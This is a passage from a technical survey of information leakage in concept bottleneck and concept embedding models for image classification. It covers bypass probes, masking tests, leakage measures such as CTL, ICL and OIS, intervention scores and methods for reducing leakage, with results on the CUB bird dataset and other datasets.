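Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) tested directly for this kind of lookup in *SUB*. They generated 38,400 synthetic images of 33 CUB species, each with one attribute changed, and used automatic and human checks to discard failed changes. In their example, a CBM shown a blue jay with a yellow crown predicted the complete concept list of an ordinary blue jay, including a blue crown. The CBMs they tested could not reliably detect the substituted attributes.

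Per-image labels reduce the benefit of inferring concepts from the species but may not eliminate it. Saralajew and colleagues trained a CEM on per-image labels. Its predictions agreed with per-image labels on 79.8% of pairs and with class-level labels, which were not used in its training, on 84.1%. Training may have averaged out the workers' mistakes, or the encoder may still have inferred some concepts from the species.

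An auditor who picks the wrong reference can miss leakage. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, also compare classifiers trained on true and on predicted concepts. They start with the concepts least correlated with the label, add the others one by one, and average the amounts by which the predicted concepts do better. On a scale from 0 to 1, a standard CBM scored 0.41 for leakage on a dataset of faces but only 0.10 on CUB. They describe the CUB annotations as sufficient for inferring the species, which is consistent with the concepts being labelled by class. The classifier trained on true concepts is therefore already close to perfect on CUB, which leaves predicted concepts little room to do better.

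### Predicting the label from the displayed scores

Next, the auditor freezes the model and trains simple classifiers, called probes, on its internal values. Saralajew and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to the soft scores, to the rounded scores and, for the CEM, to the vectors that its head receives. They define three gaps, all in percentage points of label accuracy:

- bypass gap = the model's own accuracy − accuracy from soft scores
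- encoding gap = accuracy from soft scores − accuracy from rounded scores
- embedding gap = accuracy from vectors − accuracy from soft scores

| Model | Training labels | Own accuracy | Soft scores | Rounded scores | Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | Per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
| CBM | Per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |
| CEM | Class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
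| CBM | Class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |

With per-image labels, the CEM has a bypass gap of about 15 points, which is accuracy the probe could not reproduce from the scores a user sees. The probe could reproduce it from the vectors, with an embedding gap of about 16 points. The encoding gap is about 13 points, so the exact scores also carry species information that rounding removes. The CBM's rounded scores still give 52.1% accuracy, well above the reference.

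With class-level labels, the CEM's encoding gap nearly vanishes because the species information survives rounding. Saralajew and colleagues confirmed this by matching each image's rounded scores to the species whose list of labels differed from them in the fewest places. For the CEM, this lookup alone gave the right species for 70.5% of images, and the nearest list differed from the rounded scores in about 4 of 112 places on average. Passing only hard scores to the head therefore doesn't show that the scores are free of extra information.

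A CBM has no path around its scores, yet its bypass gaps are 1.0 and 3.6 points, which helps to estimate the margin of error for these gaps. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that training may explain part of the CBM's gap, because its head is trained together with the encoder, while the probe is trained afterwards. A similar effect could account for a few points of the CEM's gap, but hardly for 15.

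The probe may also be too simple. Saralajew and colleagues consider logistic regression strong enough because it roughly matched the CEM's own accuracy when fitted to the model's vectors, but that check doesn't cover the soft scores. In the four-score example, a single score determined the label, yet a linear classifier couldn't recover it. An auditor can also fit a nonlinear probe to the soft scores. If it closes the gap, the scores contained the missing information.

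A bypass gap of zero doesn't show that the concept names mean anything. Some recent CBMs use a linear encoder layer W₁ on top of fixed image features h, followed by a linear head W₂. Their output is W₂W₁h, and W₂W₁ is a single matrix, so they can behave like an ordinary linear classifier. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave such models random strings of letters as concepts, and the models still reached more than 85% accuracy on a 100-class image dataset. Every prediction passed through the concept scores, so a probe could find no bypass. When they added a nonlinear step to the encoder, replacing relevant concepts with random ones lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points. Retraining with nonsense concepts is therefore a useful extra check, especially when a language model supplied the concept list.

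### Where the species information enters the scores

Saralajew and colleagues built a series of models that differ in a few design choices to find out how species information gets into the concept scores. In each model, the encoder produces a grid of feature vectors, one per image location. For each concept, the model projects these vectors and compares the results with a learned vector. The concept's score is the best match anywhere in the image. A linear probe then predicts the species from the frozen scores alone, so no information can bypass them.

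The main choice is the receptive field, the part of the image that can affect one feature vector. In a standard ResNet50 encoder, it covers most or all of the image. In a BagNet encoder, it is a small square patch. The images here are 224 pixels wide, and all the models below were trained on class-level labels.

| Encoder | Projection | Training objective | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy from scores |
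|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | One per concept | Concepts | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | One per concept | Concepts | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | One per concept | Concepts | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | One per concept | Concepts | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | One per concept | Concepts and label | 70.6% | 55.0% |
| ResNet50 | Shared | Concepts | 82.5% | 64.7% |
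| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Shared | Concepts | 77.2% | 20.6% |

Replacing the ResNet50 with a model that sees only 33-pixel patches lowers label accuracy from 72% to 43% but concept accuracy by only about five points. Most of the lost species information probably came from evidence spread over an area larger than one patch. Even smaller patches make a less informative test, because many shapes and patterns don't fit in them and concept accuracy falls.

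Adding the label error to the training objective raises label accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowers concept accuracy from 90% to 71%. The scores separate species better but are less accurate measures of their concepts. Using local patches and separate projections doesn't prevent this.

Label accuracy fell with shared projections, although one would expect more species information to spread among concepts that use the same features. It probably fell because these models score only the direction of a vector. One shared vector can point toward several concepts only if their learned vectors nearly coincide, so it is hard for one vector to match both the color and the pattern of a wing. This comparison is therefore weak evidence about shared features in an ordinary CBM.

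An ordinary CBM also uses the length of the feature vector. Its score for concept i is

sᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖ · ‖g(x)‖ · cos θᵢ,

where g(x) is the feature vector, wᵢ is the concept's weight vector and θᵢ is the angle between them. In a standard CBM, Saralajew and colleagues found that the product of the two lengths explained 99.7% of the variance in the scores. A long feature vector pushed many scores to their extremes at once. When they fixed both lengths at 1, concept accuracy barely moved (82.8% to 81.6%), but label accuracy collapsed from 39.8% to 3.4%. They infer that the length carries species information. The model in this experiment had one shared feature vector, however, so competition between concepts may explain part of the collapse.

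The model with 33-pixel patches, separate projections, direction-only scores and no label supervision reaches 43% accuracy with class-level labels and 25% with per-image labels. Both results are near the reference, which suggests that the model's scores contain about as much species information as the annotations do. Saralajew and colleagues caution that they did not test every combination of choices, and that replacing an encoder may change more than its receptive field. They treat the experiment as evidence about mechanisms, not an exact division of the accuracy among causes.

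Depth may be one of those other differences. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) trained encoders with three to seven layers on synthetic images of triangles and squares, in which each shape was independent of the others. They searched for the changes to pixels outside a concept's own region that would move its score the most. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes moved scores by at least 0.4 on average for every encoder, and by more than 0.9 for seven-layer encoders. Deeper encoders remained more vulnerable when the receptive field stayed the same. This test measures how far an attacker can push a score, which may have little to do with how much species information the score carries on ordinary photographs. Still, an auditor shouldn't assume that the receptive field is the only design choice that matters.

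### Whether a score follows the part it names

A concept score can contain the right amount of species information but draw it from the wrong part of the image. In the patch-based model, each score is based on the best match anywhere in the image, so the score for "yellow wing" may come from the head. Saralajew and colleagues could test this exactly because each score comes from one known patch. They used the positions of 15 body parts recorded in CUB and counted a hit when the center of the patch was within about 34 pixels of the named part.

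| Part named by the concept | Hits with class-level labels | Hits with per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model relied mostly on the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. The head is a good indicator of the species, and the species determines all 112 labels. Per-image labels reduced this reliance but didn't eliminate it. The test covers only concepts that the model correctly predicted as present and whose part was visible, so it can't show what causes false positives. It also excludes concepts such as overall size and shape, which have no particular location.

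Most concept models don't trace a concept's score to a single image patch, so auditors have to estimate the relevant region. Huang, Song and colleagues did this in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), using an attribution method that produces a heat map for each concept. They drew a box 90 pixels wide around the map's peak and checked whether it contained the named part. For a standard CBM tested with eight different encoders, it did in only 11.7% to 26.2% of cases. The heat maps are approximations, so the attribution method may have caused some of the misses.

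Even if a model locates a concept correctly, that doesn't prove that the concept's score depends on what is at that location. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* that a deep network's features at one location can encode information from elsewhere in the image. A more direct test is to remove the part of the image where the concept appears and check whether the score changes. In one example from Huang and colleagues, removing a bird's head from the image only lowered a CBM's probability for "gray forehead" from 86.4% to 82.7%.

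Removing any part of an image may disturb a model, so this test needs controls. Yan and colleagues compared the target with other regions of the same object that were about the same size and didn't overlap it. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that each concept names and compared the effect with blurring a random region or an unrelated part. The CEM's score fell by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 0.017 more than for a random region and only 0.003 more than for an unrelated part. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, so a user watching the score would often have seen almost no sign of what changed the decision.

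In the patch-based model, blurring the named part lowered the score by 0.437, which was 0.355 more than blurring a random region. This drop isn't directly comparable to the CEM's because the patch-based model's scores run from −1 to 1, and its encoder and image cropping are different. The model also relied more on heads than the average shows. Blurring the head lowered scores for head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered scores for their concepts by only 0.135.

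Other versions of the test gave similar results for the CEM and related models. Raman and colleagues blacked out regions of CUB images and found that the CEM's scores changed by 0.035 when they hid the relevant part and by 0.034 when they hid irrelevant ones. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) applied a deletion test to label-free CBMs, which learn concepts without human concept annotations. According to Saralajew and colleagues, those models kept 87% to 90% of a concept's score after its region was deleted.

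The probes are better evidence of a bypass than the CEM's changed predictions, which may not have come from information in its vectors. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (Huang, Lai and Yue, 2026) reports a similar pattern in an ordinary CBM, which has no concept vectors to carry extra information. Masking the background of CUB images lowered the CBM's label accuracy from 65.3% to 36.0%, but its concept accuracy only from 90.8% to 85.3%, or about six more wrong concepts per image. The CEM's label accuracy fell from 68.8% to 35.4% and its concept accuracy from 91.5% to 86.1%. These results come from one training run per model, but they show how sensitive a head can be to small changes in its inputs. The 19.4% figure also has no control for the effect of blurring in general.

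Saralajew and colleagues tested a condition that interventions need, but not interventions themselves. If the head has learned to treat the "curved bill" score as evidence of the species, a person who inspects the bill and corrects the score gives the head a number with a different meaning from the one it learned. The researchers don't want to remove every source of extra accuracy, and they agree with Espinosa Zarlenga that some leakage can be harmless when the concept list is incomplete. But they want auditors to identify the source of the extra accuracy before crediting it to the concepts.

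A model can pass the masking test and still respond to the wrong evidence. In one of the seven-layer CBMs that Raman and colleagues trained on synthetic shapes, masking a concept's own shape changed its score by 0.50, while masking another shape changed it by only 0.05, as an auditor would hope. But when they searched for the most damaging pixel changes outside the concept's region, they could move the same model's scores across the full range from 0 to 1.

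## Measuring leakage with scores and interventions

Probes and masking tests help locate the source of a model's accuracy, but they don't measure how much extra information each concept score carries. Some proposed measures estimate this information directly from the scores. Others replace the scores, or retrain the model, and record how label accuracy changes.

### Information about the label

Parisini and colleagues define a concepts-task leakage score (CTL), which compares what a concept's score reveals about the label with what the concept's true value reveals. For concept i,

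CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

Dividing by the label's entropy puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaging over the concepts gives the model's CTL. An auditor needs the scores, labels and true concept values for a set of test inputs, but not the model's weights. Because real scores are continuous, Parisini and colleagues estimate the mutual information from the distances between neighboring data points.

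In the four-score example, the score carries the label's full 1 bit and the true concept carries none, so CTL is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1. Rounding removes that information, so CTL falls to 0.

CTL describes what the best possible classifier could extract from a score, which may be much more than the model's own head extracts. A CTL of 1 therefore doesn't mean that the head uses the information. CTL is 1 here whatever head the model has, even though a linear head can't fully recover the label from this score alone. It would still be 1 if the four distinct values differed only in the fourth decimal place.

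CTL can also be too low, because it is a difference and a loss of information can cancel a gain. Suppose the label records two coin tosses, the concept is the first toss, and the encoder has learned the second toss by mistake. The score and the true concept each carry 1 of the label's 2 bits, so CTL is 0, even though all the information in the score is leakage. Concept accuracy of 50% would expose this extreme case, but partial cancellation is harder to notice.

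Leakage can be low on average but large in total. A label with 158 equally common classes has an entropy of about 7.3 bits. A score that leaks 0.2 bits has a CTL of 0.03, but 40 such scores could together leak up to 8 bits, more than is needed to identify the class.

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested models on PartImageNet, a set of photographs with annotated object parts. A classifier trained on the true concepts reached only about 12% label accuracy. Models with hard scores reached 9% to 10%, and models with soft scores or concept vectors reached 71% to 75%. Concept accuracy was 98% or 99% for all of these models. CTL was close to zero for the hard models and higher for the soft ones, on this dataset and two others. *CBM-Bench* suggests that high concept accuracy limits how much the soft models leak. But on PartImageNet the soft models beat the classifier trained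 on true concepts by about 60 percentage points, so they must have used a lot of other information.

### Information about other concepts

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) applies the same idea to pairs of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

Suppose a model has two independent concepts, each present half the time. The second concept's score equals its true value. The first concept's score has four equally common values, one for each combination of the two concepts. The scores have entropies of 2 bits and 1 bit and share 1 bit of information, so ICL is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. ICL is symmetric in the two scores, so an auditor can't tell from it which score carries the extra information.

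Parisini and colleagues use CTL and ICL to compare models but set no threshold for an acceptable level of leakage. They call one model leakier than another if both scores are clearly higher, or if one is clearly higher and the other is about the same. If one score is higher and the other is lower, their rule doesn't rank the models.

An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed in 2023, tests each direction separately. For every ordered pair of concepts, the auditor trains a small network to predict the true value of concept j from the score of concept i and records its AUC. Doing the same with true values as inputs gives a second table of AUCs. For k concepts, the score is

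OIS = (2/k) · √(Σᵢⱼ (AUC from score i − AUC from true value i)²).

With the 112 bird concepts, this takes 12,432 networks for the predicted scores alone. OIS doesn't use the label, so it can't directly detect label information that isn't also information about another concept.

Parisini and colleagues found that OIS was above zero for hard models on every dataset they tried, and about as high as for models with substantial leakage. CTL and ICL did not differ significantly from zero for the same hard models. OIS also varied widely when they recomputed it for a single model, because each computation trains new networks. The high values may also come from the formula, which squares the differences, so an AUC that is too low raises the score as much as one that is too high. If every AUC is off by 0.05 in either direction, OIS is 0.1 even without leakage.

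This comparison comes from researchers proposing a rival measure, and it assumes that hard models have no leakage by construction. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* cites earlier evidence that hard concepts also leak, though less. They can leak because an encoder's mistakes can carry information about the label. If the encoder in the four-score example wrongly marked the concept as present whenever it was absent and the label was 1, the rounded score would carry 0.31 bits about the label. A nonzero result for a hard model is therefore not always an error in the measure.

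### Conditional mutual information

CTL and ICL are computed from scores one or two at a time and can miss information that only appears when a classifier combines scores. Suppose an irrelevant feature, such as a shadow, appears at random in half the images. One concept's score is slightly higher when the shadow is present. Another concept's score is slightly higher when either the shadow is present or the label is 1, but not both. If the label is balanced and the true concepts are unrelated to it and to each other, neither score alone reveals the label, and the two scores are independent. CTL and ICL are then both 0, even though comparing the two shifts reveals the label every time.

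The conditional mutual information I(y; ĉ | c) is 1 bit in this case because it is computed from all the scores together. An auditor without true values could condition on the model's rounded scores instead, but would miss any leakage that remains after rounding.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* estimates leakage by training one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true concepts and the scores. Each classifier's entropy estimate is the average of −log p on held-out data, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. The leakage estimate is the first classifier's average minus the second's.

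The classifiers' confidence has to match their accuracy. Suppose the true concepts carry no information about a balanced label, so the first average is 1 bit, and the second classifier is right 90% of the time. If it always reports 90% confidence, its average is 0.47 bits, and the leakage estimate is 0.53 bits. If it reports 99% confidence, the estimate falls to 0.32 bits. At 99.99%, the estimate is −0.33 bits, but mutual information can't be negative. The paper therefore rescales each classifier's confidence before computing the averages.

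The researchers tested the method on synthetic data with 30 levels of built-in leakage, 500 to 10,000 examples, and 50 or 200 concepts. Estimates generally rose with the built-in leakage, so the method can rank different amounts of leakage. Boosted decision trees (XGBoost) gave the steadiest results, and a few estimates in the smallest settings were negative. Because almost all the experiments used synthetic data, they reveal little about how accurate an estimate is for a real model. An auditor should try several classifiers, because the estimate will be too low if the classifier that receives the scores is too weak, and too high if the one that receives only the true concepts is too weak.

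### Replacing scores with true values

An intervention tests whether the head depends on the extra information. In the four-score example, a nonlinear head predicts every label correctly. Replacing the score with the concept's true value, 0 or 1, removes all of the score's information about the label. Accuracy therefore drops from 100% to 50%, whatever the head does with the new inputs.

Parisini and colleagues turn this into an intervention score:

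S_int = (accuracy of a new head trained on true concepts) − (accuracy of the model's own head when given true concepts).

The new head has the same form as the model's own, so including it keeps the score from counting errors that any head of that form would make on the true concepts. The auditor corrects every concept, so the order doesn't matter. This requires true concept values, permission to overwrite the model's internal concept scores, and training data for the new head.

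In the four-score example, the new head also reaches only 50%, so S_int is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, even though the score leaks the entire label. An auditor should therefore report the model's ordinary accuracy next to S_int, so that readers can see the fall from 100% to 50% that S_int alone doesn't show.

Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models that standard accuracy figures could barely distinguish:

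| Dataset | Models compared | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | S_int |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Probabilities or logits, λ = 5 | 0.993 and 0.995 | 0.990 and 0.991 | 0.000 and 0.301 |
| dSprites | Logits, λ = 5 or 0.5 | 0.993 and 0.992 | 0.965 and 0.965 | 0.000 and 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.1 or 0.01 | 1.000 and 1.000 | 1.000 and 1.000 | 0.000 and 0.674 |

The two 3dshapes models made almost no errors on concepts or labels, but correcting every concept reduced one model's accuracy by 67 points and did not reduce the other's. CTL and ICL identified the leakier model in all three pairs. The uncertainty in OIS was too large to distinguish the models in a pair.

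They also correlated each measure with S_int across many models on eight datasets: two versions of each synthetic dataset, the CUB birds and a set of skin-lesion images. The correlation was between 0.49 and 0.84 for CTL, between 0.41 and 0.86 for ICL, and between −0.06 and 0.82 for OIS. CTL had a higher correlation than OIS on all eight. ICL had a slightly lower one than OIS on three, although Parisini and colleagues describe both of their scores as systematically better. A correlation of 0.49 accounts for only 24% of the variation in S_int, and one of 0.84 for 71%, so CTL can't replace an intervention test. The comparison also treats S_int as the standard, even though S_int fails in cases like the four-score example.

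### What a good or bad intervention result means

A head that relies only on the concepts' true values should do no worse when it receives them. Parisini and colleagues therefore argue that a poor intervention result always indicates leakage, while a good result doesn't rule it out.

Correcting all the scores removes any leaked information before the head can use it, so a good result is weak evidence against leakage. In normal use the head receives the original scores, and a head that handles 0 and 1 correctly can still use information in the decimals between them. The scores may also contain information that the current head does not use but a retrained head would.

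A poor result is strong evidence of leakage, but a model without leakage can also produce one. Suppose the label is 1 when at least two of three independent concepts are present. The first concept's score is 0.45 for absent and 0.55 for present, and the other two scores are exactly 0 or 1. Each score has one value per state, so nothing leaks. A linear head with weights of 10, 1 and 1 and a cutoff of 6 predicts every label correctly. Correcting the first score to 0 or 1 makes its effect ten times as large, so the head follows that concept alone and is right only 75% of the time, which gives an S_int of 0.25.

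An auditor can avoid this false alarm by replacing each score with the model's average score for the correct state. In this example, the replacements are 0.45 and 0.55, and the loss disappears. In the four-score example, they are 0.35 and 0.65, and accuracy still falls to chance, as it should. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) uses such averages for models whose scores have no natural value for "present".

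Intervention results are particularly misleading for concept embedding models (CEMs), because correcting a concept selects a vector that can still carry leaked information. Parisini and colleagues report that CEMs with more leakage can respond better to interventions.

For CEMs, they instead estimate I(vector; y) / H(y) and average it over the concepts. They don't subtract the corresponding value for the true concepts, because the estimate's bias changes with the number of dimensions. For the same reason, scores are comparable only between CEMs whose vectors have the same length. In their tests, label accuracy closely followed this score but was unrelated to concept accuracy.

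### Replacing scores with the model's own answers

An intervention supplies a correct answer and also replaces the original score or vector. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) separates these two effects with a control that repeats each intervention using the model's own answer, rounded to present or absent. This adds no knowledge about the concept, so any change in accuracy comes from the replacement.

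Their benchmark uses images of cartoon robots of two types. A known rule determines a robot's type from its body parts, and the concept list covers only six of the ten foot shapes. The table gives the leakage scores for four architectures and the average percentage-point change in accuracy on the robots whose concepts the researchers replaced.

| Model | CTL | ICL | Own rounded answers | True values |
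|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 | −6.7 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 | +3.5 |

The CBM has a positive CTL, but replacing its scores with rounded ones did not change its accuracy. Its head apparently did not use the decimals, which fits the earlier point that CTL counts unused information. True values raised the CEM's accuracy by 9 points, so an ordinary intervention test would have looked reassuring. The control shows that the replacement itself lowered accuracy by 18 points, which the correct values more than offset. ProbCBM, which represents each concept by a probability distribution, lost accuracy with both rounded and true values.

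ECBM, an energy-based model, predicts the label from its encoding of the image and uses the concepts only after someone intervenes. It has the lowest leakage scores because its ordinary predictions don't depend on its concept scores, which therefore carry almost no extra information. CTL and ICL measure leakage only in the concept scores, so they can't detect such a bypass, and a low result doesn't make ECBM the most trustworthy model. The leakage scores come from a single training run, but more runs wouldn't make them any better at detecting a bypass.

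Skirzyński and colleagues also tested a label-free CBM with a concept list written by a language model. Accuracy fell by 7.8 points whether they supplied true values or the model's own answers. They conclude that the head relied on leaked information, which any intervention removes. But part of the loss may have come from a change of scale, because they replaced each score with the 5th or 95th percentile of its training values rather than a typical value.

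On photographs of 25 bird species, correcting every concept raised the accuracy of a CBM trained on human annotations from 39.6% to 70.6% but lowered that of a label-free CBM from 84.8% to 44.5%. This comparison used one training run per model. On skin-lesion images, the accuracy of the CBM trained on annotations rose from 69.0% to 83.8%. The label-free CBM's accuracy started at 69.7%, fell to about 60% after a few corrections, and ended at 68.8% when every concept was corrected. An auditor who tried only the full correction would see almost no loss, so partial corrections are worth testing too.

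### Retraining with shuffled concepts

The shuffled-concept test checks whether a model's predictions depend on what its concepts mean. The auditor gives each training image the concept list of another image chosen at random and retrains the model. The shuffled lists preserve how often each concept occurs and how concepts relate to one another, but they no longer describe the images. If the predictions depend on the concepts' meaning, label accuracy should fall to chance.

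Park ran the test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with 892 concepts that an image-text model had labeled. A hard CBM's accuracy fell to 1.0%, which is chance. A stochastic CBM, which models correlations between concept scores, reached 5.0%. A label-free CBM reached 65.3%, about the same as its 64.8% with the correct lists. This design normally filters out poorly detected concepts, but Park had to switch the filter off because it would have removed all of them. The result therefore shows how well the head can classify images from meaningless scores, but it doesn't show that a developer would have released such a model.

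Passing this test doesn't rule out leakage. An encoder can't learn to recognize shuffled concepts, so it minimizes the concept loss by predicting the same concept frequencies for every image. Rounding then gives every image the same concept list, so the head can't tell the images apart. With the correct labels, the scores vary between images and may leak information. The test would also miss an encoder that identifies a bird's species and looks up its concepts, because shuffling destroys the link between species and concepts. Like retraining with nonsense concepts, the test is most useful when a model wrote or labeled the concept list. It requires the training data and code, which an outside auditor may not have.

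### Which measures to combine

Alshami and colleagues combine three measures into an "intervention risk":

CTL + (1 − share of the heat map inside the named part) + (1 − purity).

Purity is high when each true concept matches one predicted concept much better than any other. They call the sum a heuristic that doesn't replace its components. On one of their datasets, only about 5% to 7% of the heat map fell inside the named part, so the heat-map term added more than 0.9 to the sum for every model. A CTL of 0.03, which can be serious when there are many concepts and classes, would barely change the total.

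For an ordinary CBM, an auditor can first estimate the total leakage with conditional mutual information, then use CTL for each concept to find the scores responsible. Both measures need concept annotations for individual images, because class-level labels can make a leaky model appear to have no leakage. To see what the estimator returns when there is no leakage, the auditor can shuffle the scores among test inputs with the same true concepts and repeat the estimate. Shuffling only among inputs that also share a label would leave the leakage in place.

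Next, the auditor can replace the scores in turn with true values, the model's own rounded answers, and typical scores for the correct state, starting with a few concepts and then doing all of them. If the information estimates are high and accuracy falls when typical scores are substituted, the head is probably using leaked information. If the estimates are high but accuracy does not fall, the information is still available to any head trained later. If the estimates are low but accuracy falls, the cause is more likely a change of scale or a path around the scores.

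For a CEM, an ECBM or a model with a side channel, the auditor has to measure what the head receives, including vectors and residuals, and also run the bypass probe.

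## Removing leakage or accepting it

Reducing leakage usually lowers label accuracy because the head loses information it was using. The drop is small when the true concepts nearly determine the label, but it can be very large when they don't. The strictest methods pass the head only a yes-or-no answer for each concept. Less strict methods penalize the extra information, limit it to some decisions, or send it through a separate path. Some researchers would accept leakage if the model still responds properly when a person corrects its concepts.

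### Passing only hard concepts

A hard CBM trains its head independently, on the annotated concepts, and passes it hard scores at test time. Koh and colleagues' independent models still passed soft scores to the head at test time.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compares hard and soft models on the CUB birds and on hospital records. The hospital task is to use 22 concepts, such as "severe fever", to predict an early warning score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. In both datasets the annotated concepts completely determine the label. The table gives the share of test cases in which a model got every concept right and the share in which it got the label right.

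| Model | Birds: all concepts | Birds: label | Hospital: all concepts | Hospital: label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% | 38.7% | 45.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% | 35.6% | 48.0% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% | 32.1% | 47.9% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% | 38.7% | 46.6% |

The joint model with λ = 0.01 almost never predicted all 112 bird concepts correctly, yet it classified the species correctly in 82.1% of photographs. The sequential and joint soft models quickly got worse when their concepts were corrected, because the corrections overwrote the leaked information. The hard model and the independent soft model improved.

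The hard model's concept accuracy on the birds was probably better because it trained for longer. Its encoder minimizes the same concept loss as the independent soft model's, but Havasi and colleagues trained the hard model for 150 passes through the data and the soft one for 60. On the hospital records, where both trained for 20 passes, their concept accuracy was identical.

"Hard" concepts can also be sampled instead of rounded, which is a weaker restriction. Havasi and colleagues draw 200 lists of yes-or-no concepts at random according to the encoder's probabilities, pass each list to the head and average the predictions. Suppose the head gives a label a probability of 0 when a concept is absent and 0.8 when it is present. A concept probability of 0.6 then gives the label 0.48, and 0.7 gives it 0.56. The model's answer changes, although both probabilities round to "present". Their head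 learns only from true concepts, so training doesn't reward the encoder for exploiting these differences in probability. Training the encoder and head together through the samples restores that reward.

Even exact rounding lets a lot of information through when the concept list is long, as the experiment with random planes showed. A hundred lines can cut a flat sheet into as many as 5,051 cells, and yes-or-no answers about which side of each line a point is on identify its cell. Mahinpei and colleagues saw this effect in data with few underlying dimensions, such as handwritten digits, and concluded that rounding may never fully solve the problem. Information that gets through this way doesn't count as leakage, but a person reading the answers would not see what the head was using. A hard encoder can also pass on label information through its mistakes, or by recognizing the species and looking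 up its concepts.

### Modeling how hard concepts depend on one another

Hard models have another disadvantage if they predict each concept separately. Suppose an encoder gives "fur" and "scales" a probability of 0.5 each. If the model samples the two concepts independently, a quarter of the sampled animals have both and a quarter have neither. A soft head can learn that this pair of scores means "one or the other", but a hard head receives these impossible combinations as input.

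Havasi and colleagues therefore predict the concepts one after another, with each prediction depending on the image and on the concepts already drawn. Once the model has drawn "fur", it can give "scales" a probability near zero. This autoregressive model got every bird concept right in 81.4% of photographs and the species right in 81.7%, within a point of the best joint model. On the hospital records it had the highest label accuracy, 48.5%. Based on their reported times, training on the birds took about 4.6 hours, compared with 53 minutes for a soft model. A correction to a late concept also has to affect the earlier ones, so the model draws many lists of concepts and gives more weight to those that fit the correction.

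Park avoids the fixed order with a latent class model, which sorts images into unnamed groups. Concepts are independent within a group but dependent overall, because the image's group is uncertain. Suppose two groups are equally likely, and "black crown" and "black throat" each have a probability of 0.9 in the first group and 0.1 in the second. Before any correction, the probability of a black throat is 0.5. If a user confirms a black crown, the probability of the first group rises to 0.9, and that of a black throat rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The update is exact and needs only one multiplication per group for each correction.

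On CUB, this model classified species with 72.4% accuracy, compared with 67.3% for an ordinary hard CBM and 67.5% for a soft one. After a user corrected the five most uncertain concepts, its accuracy rose to 96.9%, while the ordinary hard CBM reached 76.8%. Some of that gain may be specific to CUB, where all birds of a species share one list of concept labels, so each correction also narrows down the species.

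Park reports finding no concept leakage in this model. But the label error reaches its encoder through sampled concepts, which can reward the encoder for adjusting its probabilities. The group probabilities also depend on the whole image. One group in the bird model contained blackbirds, a grackle, a crow and other uniformly black species from three families. This group makes sense as a visual profile, but the model may assign "black throat" to a bird because of its wings.

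### Penalizing the extra information

A developer can keep soft scores and make the extra information expensive. In the Minimal CBM of Almudévar and colleagues, training pulls each score towards a fixed target, 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. For a yes-or-no concept with target t, the penalty on a score centered at m is

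γ · (m − t)² / 2,

where γ sets its strength. If every image with the concept produced a score centered at exactly 3, the score could reveal nothing else about the image. A correction also becomes well defined, because setting the score to 3 gives the head a value it has met in training.

To test the method, they left some factors out of the concept list. They then measured the fraction of uncertainty about these hidden factors that the scores removed, beyond what the true concepts already explained. Two of their datasets, MPI3D and Shapes3D, consist of images with known factors such as shape, color and position. In both, the label is an object's shape.

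| Model | MPI3D: hidden factor | MPI3D: label | Shapes3D: hidden factors | Shapes3D: label | CUB: hidden factors | CUB: label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.1% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Minimal, low γ | 10.7% | 92.7% | 2.5% | 100.0% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Minimal, medium γ | 6.7% | 46.0% | 0.2% | 32.2% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Minimal, high γ | 0.0% | 24.9% | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |
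| Hard, autoregressive | – | 24.2% | – | 29.7% | – | 75.5% |

(The last row has no figures for hidden factors because Almudévar and colleagues measured them before rounding, so they don't describe what the head receives.)

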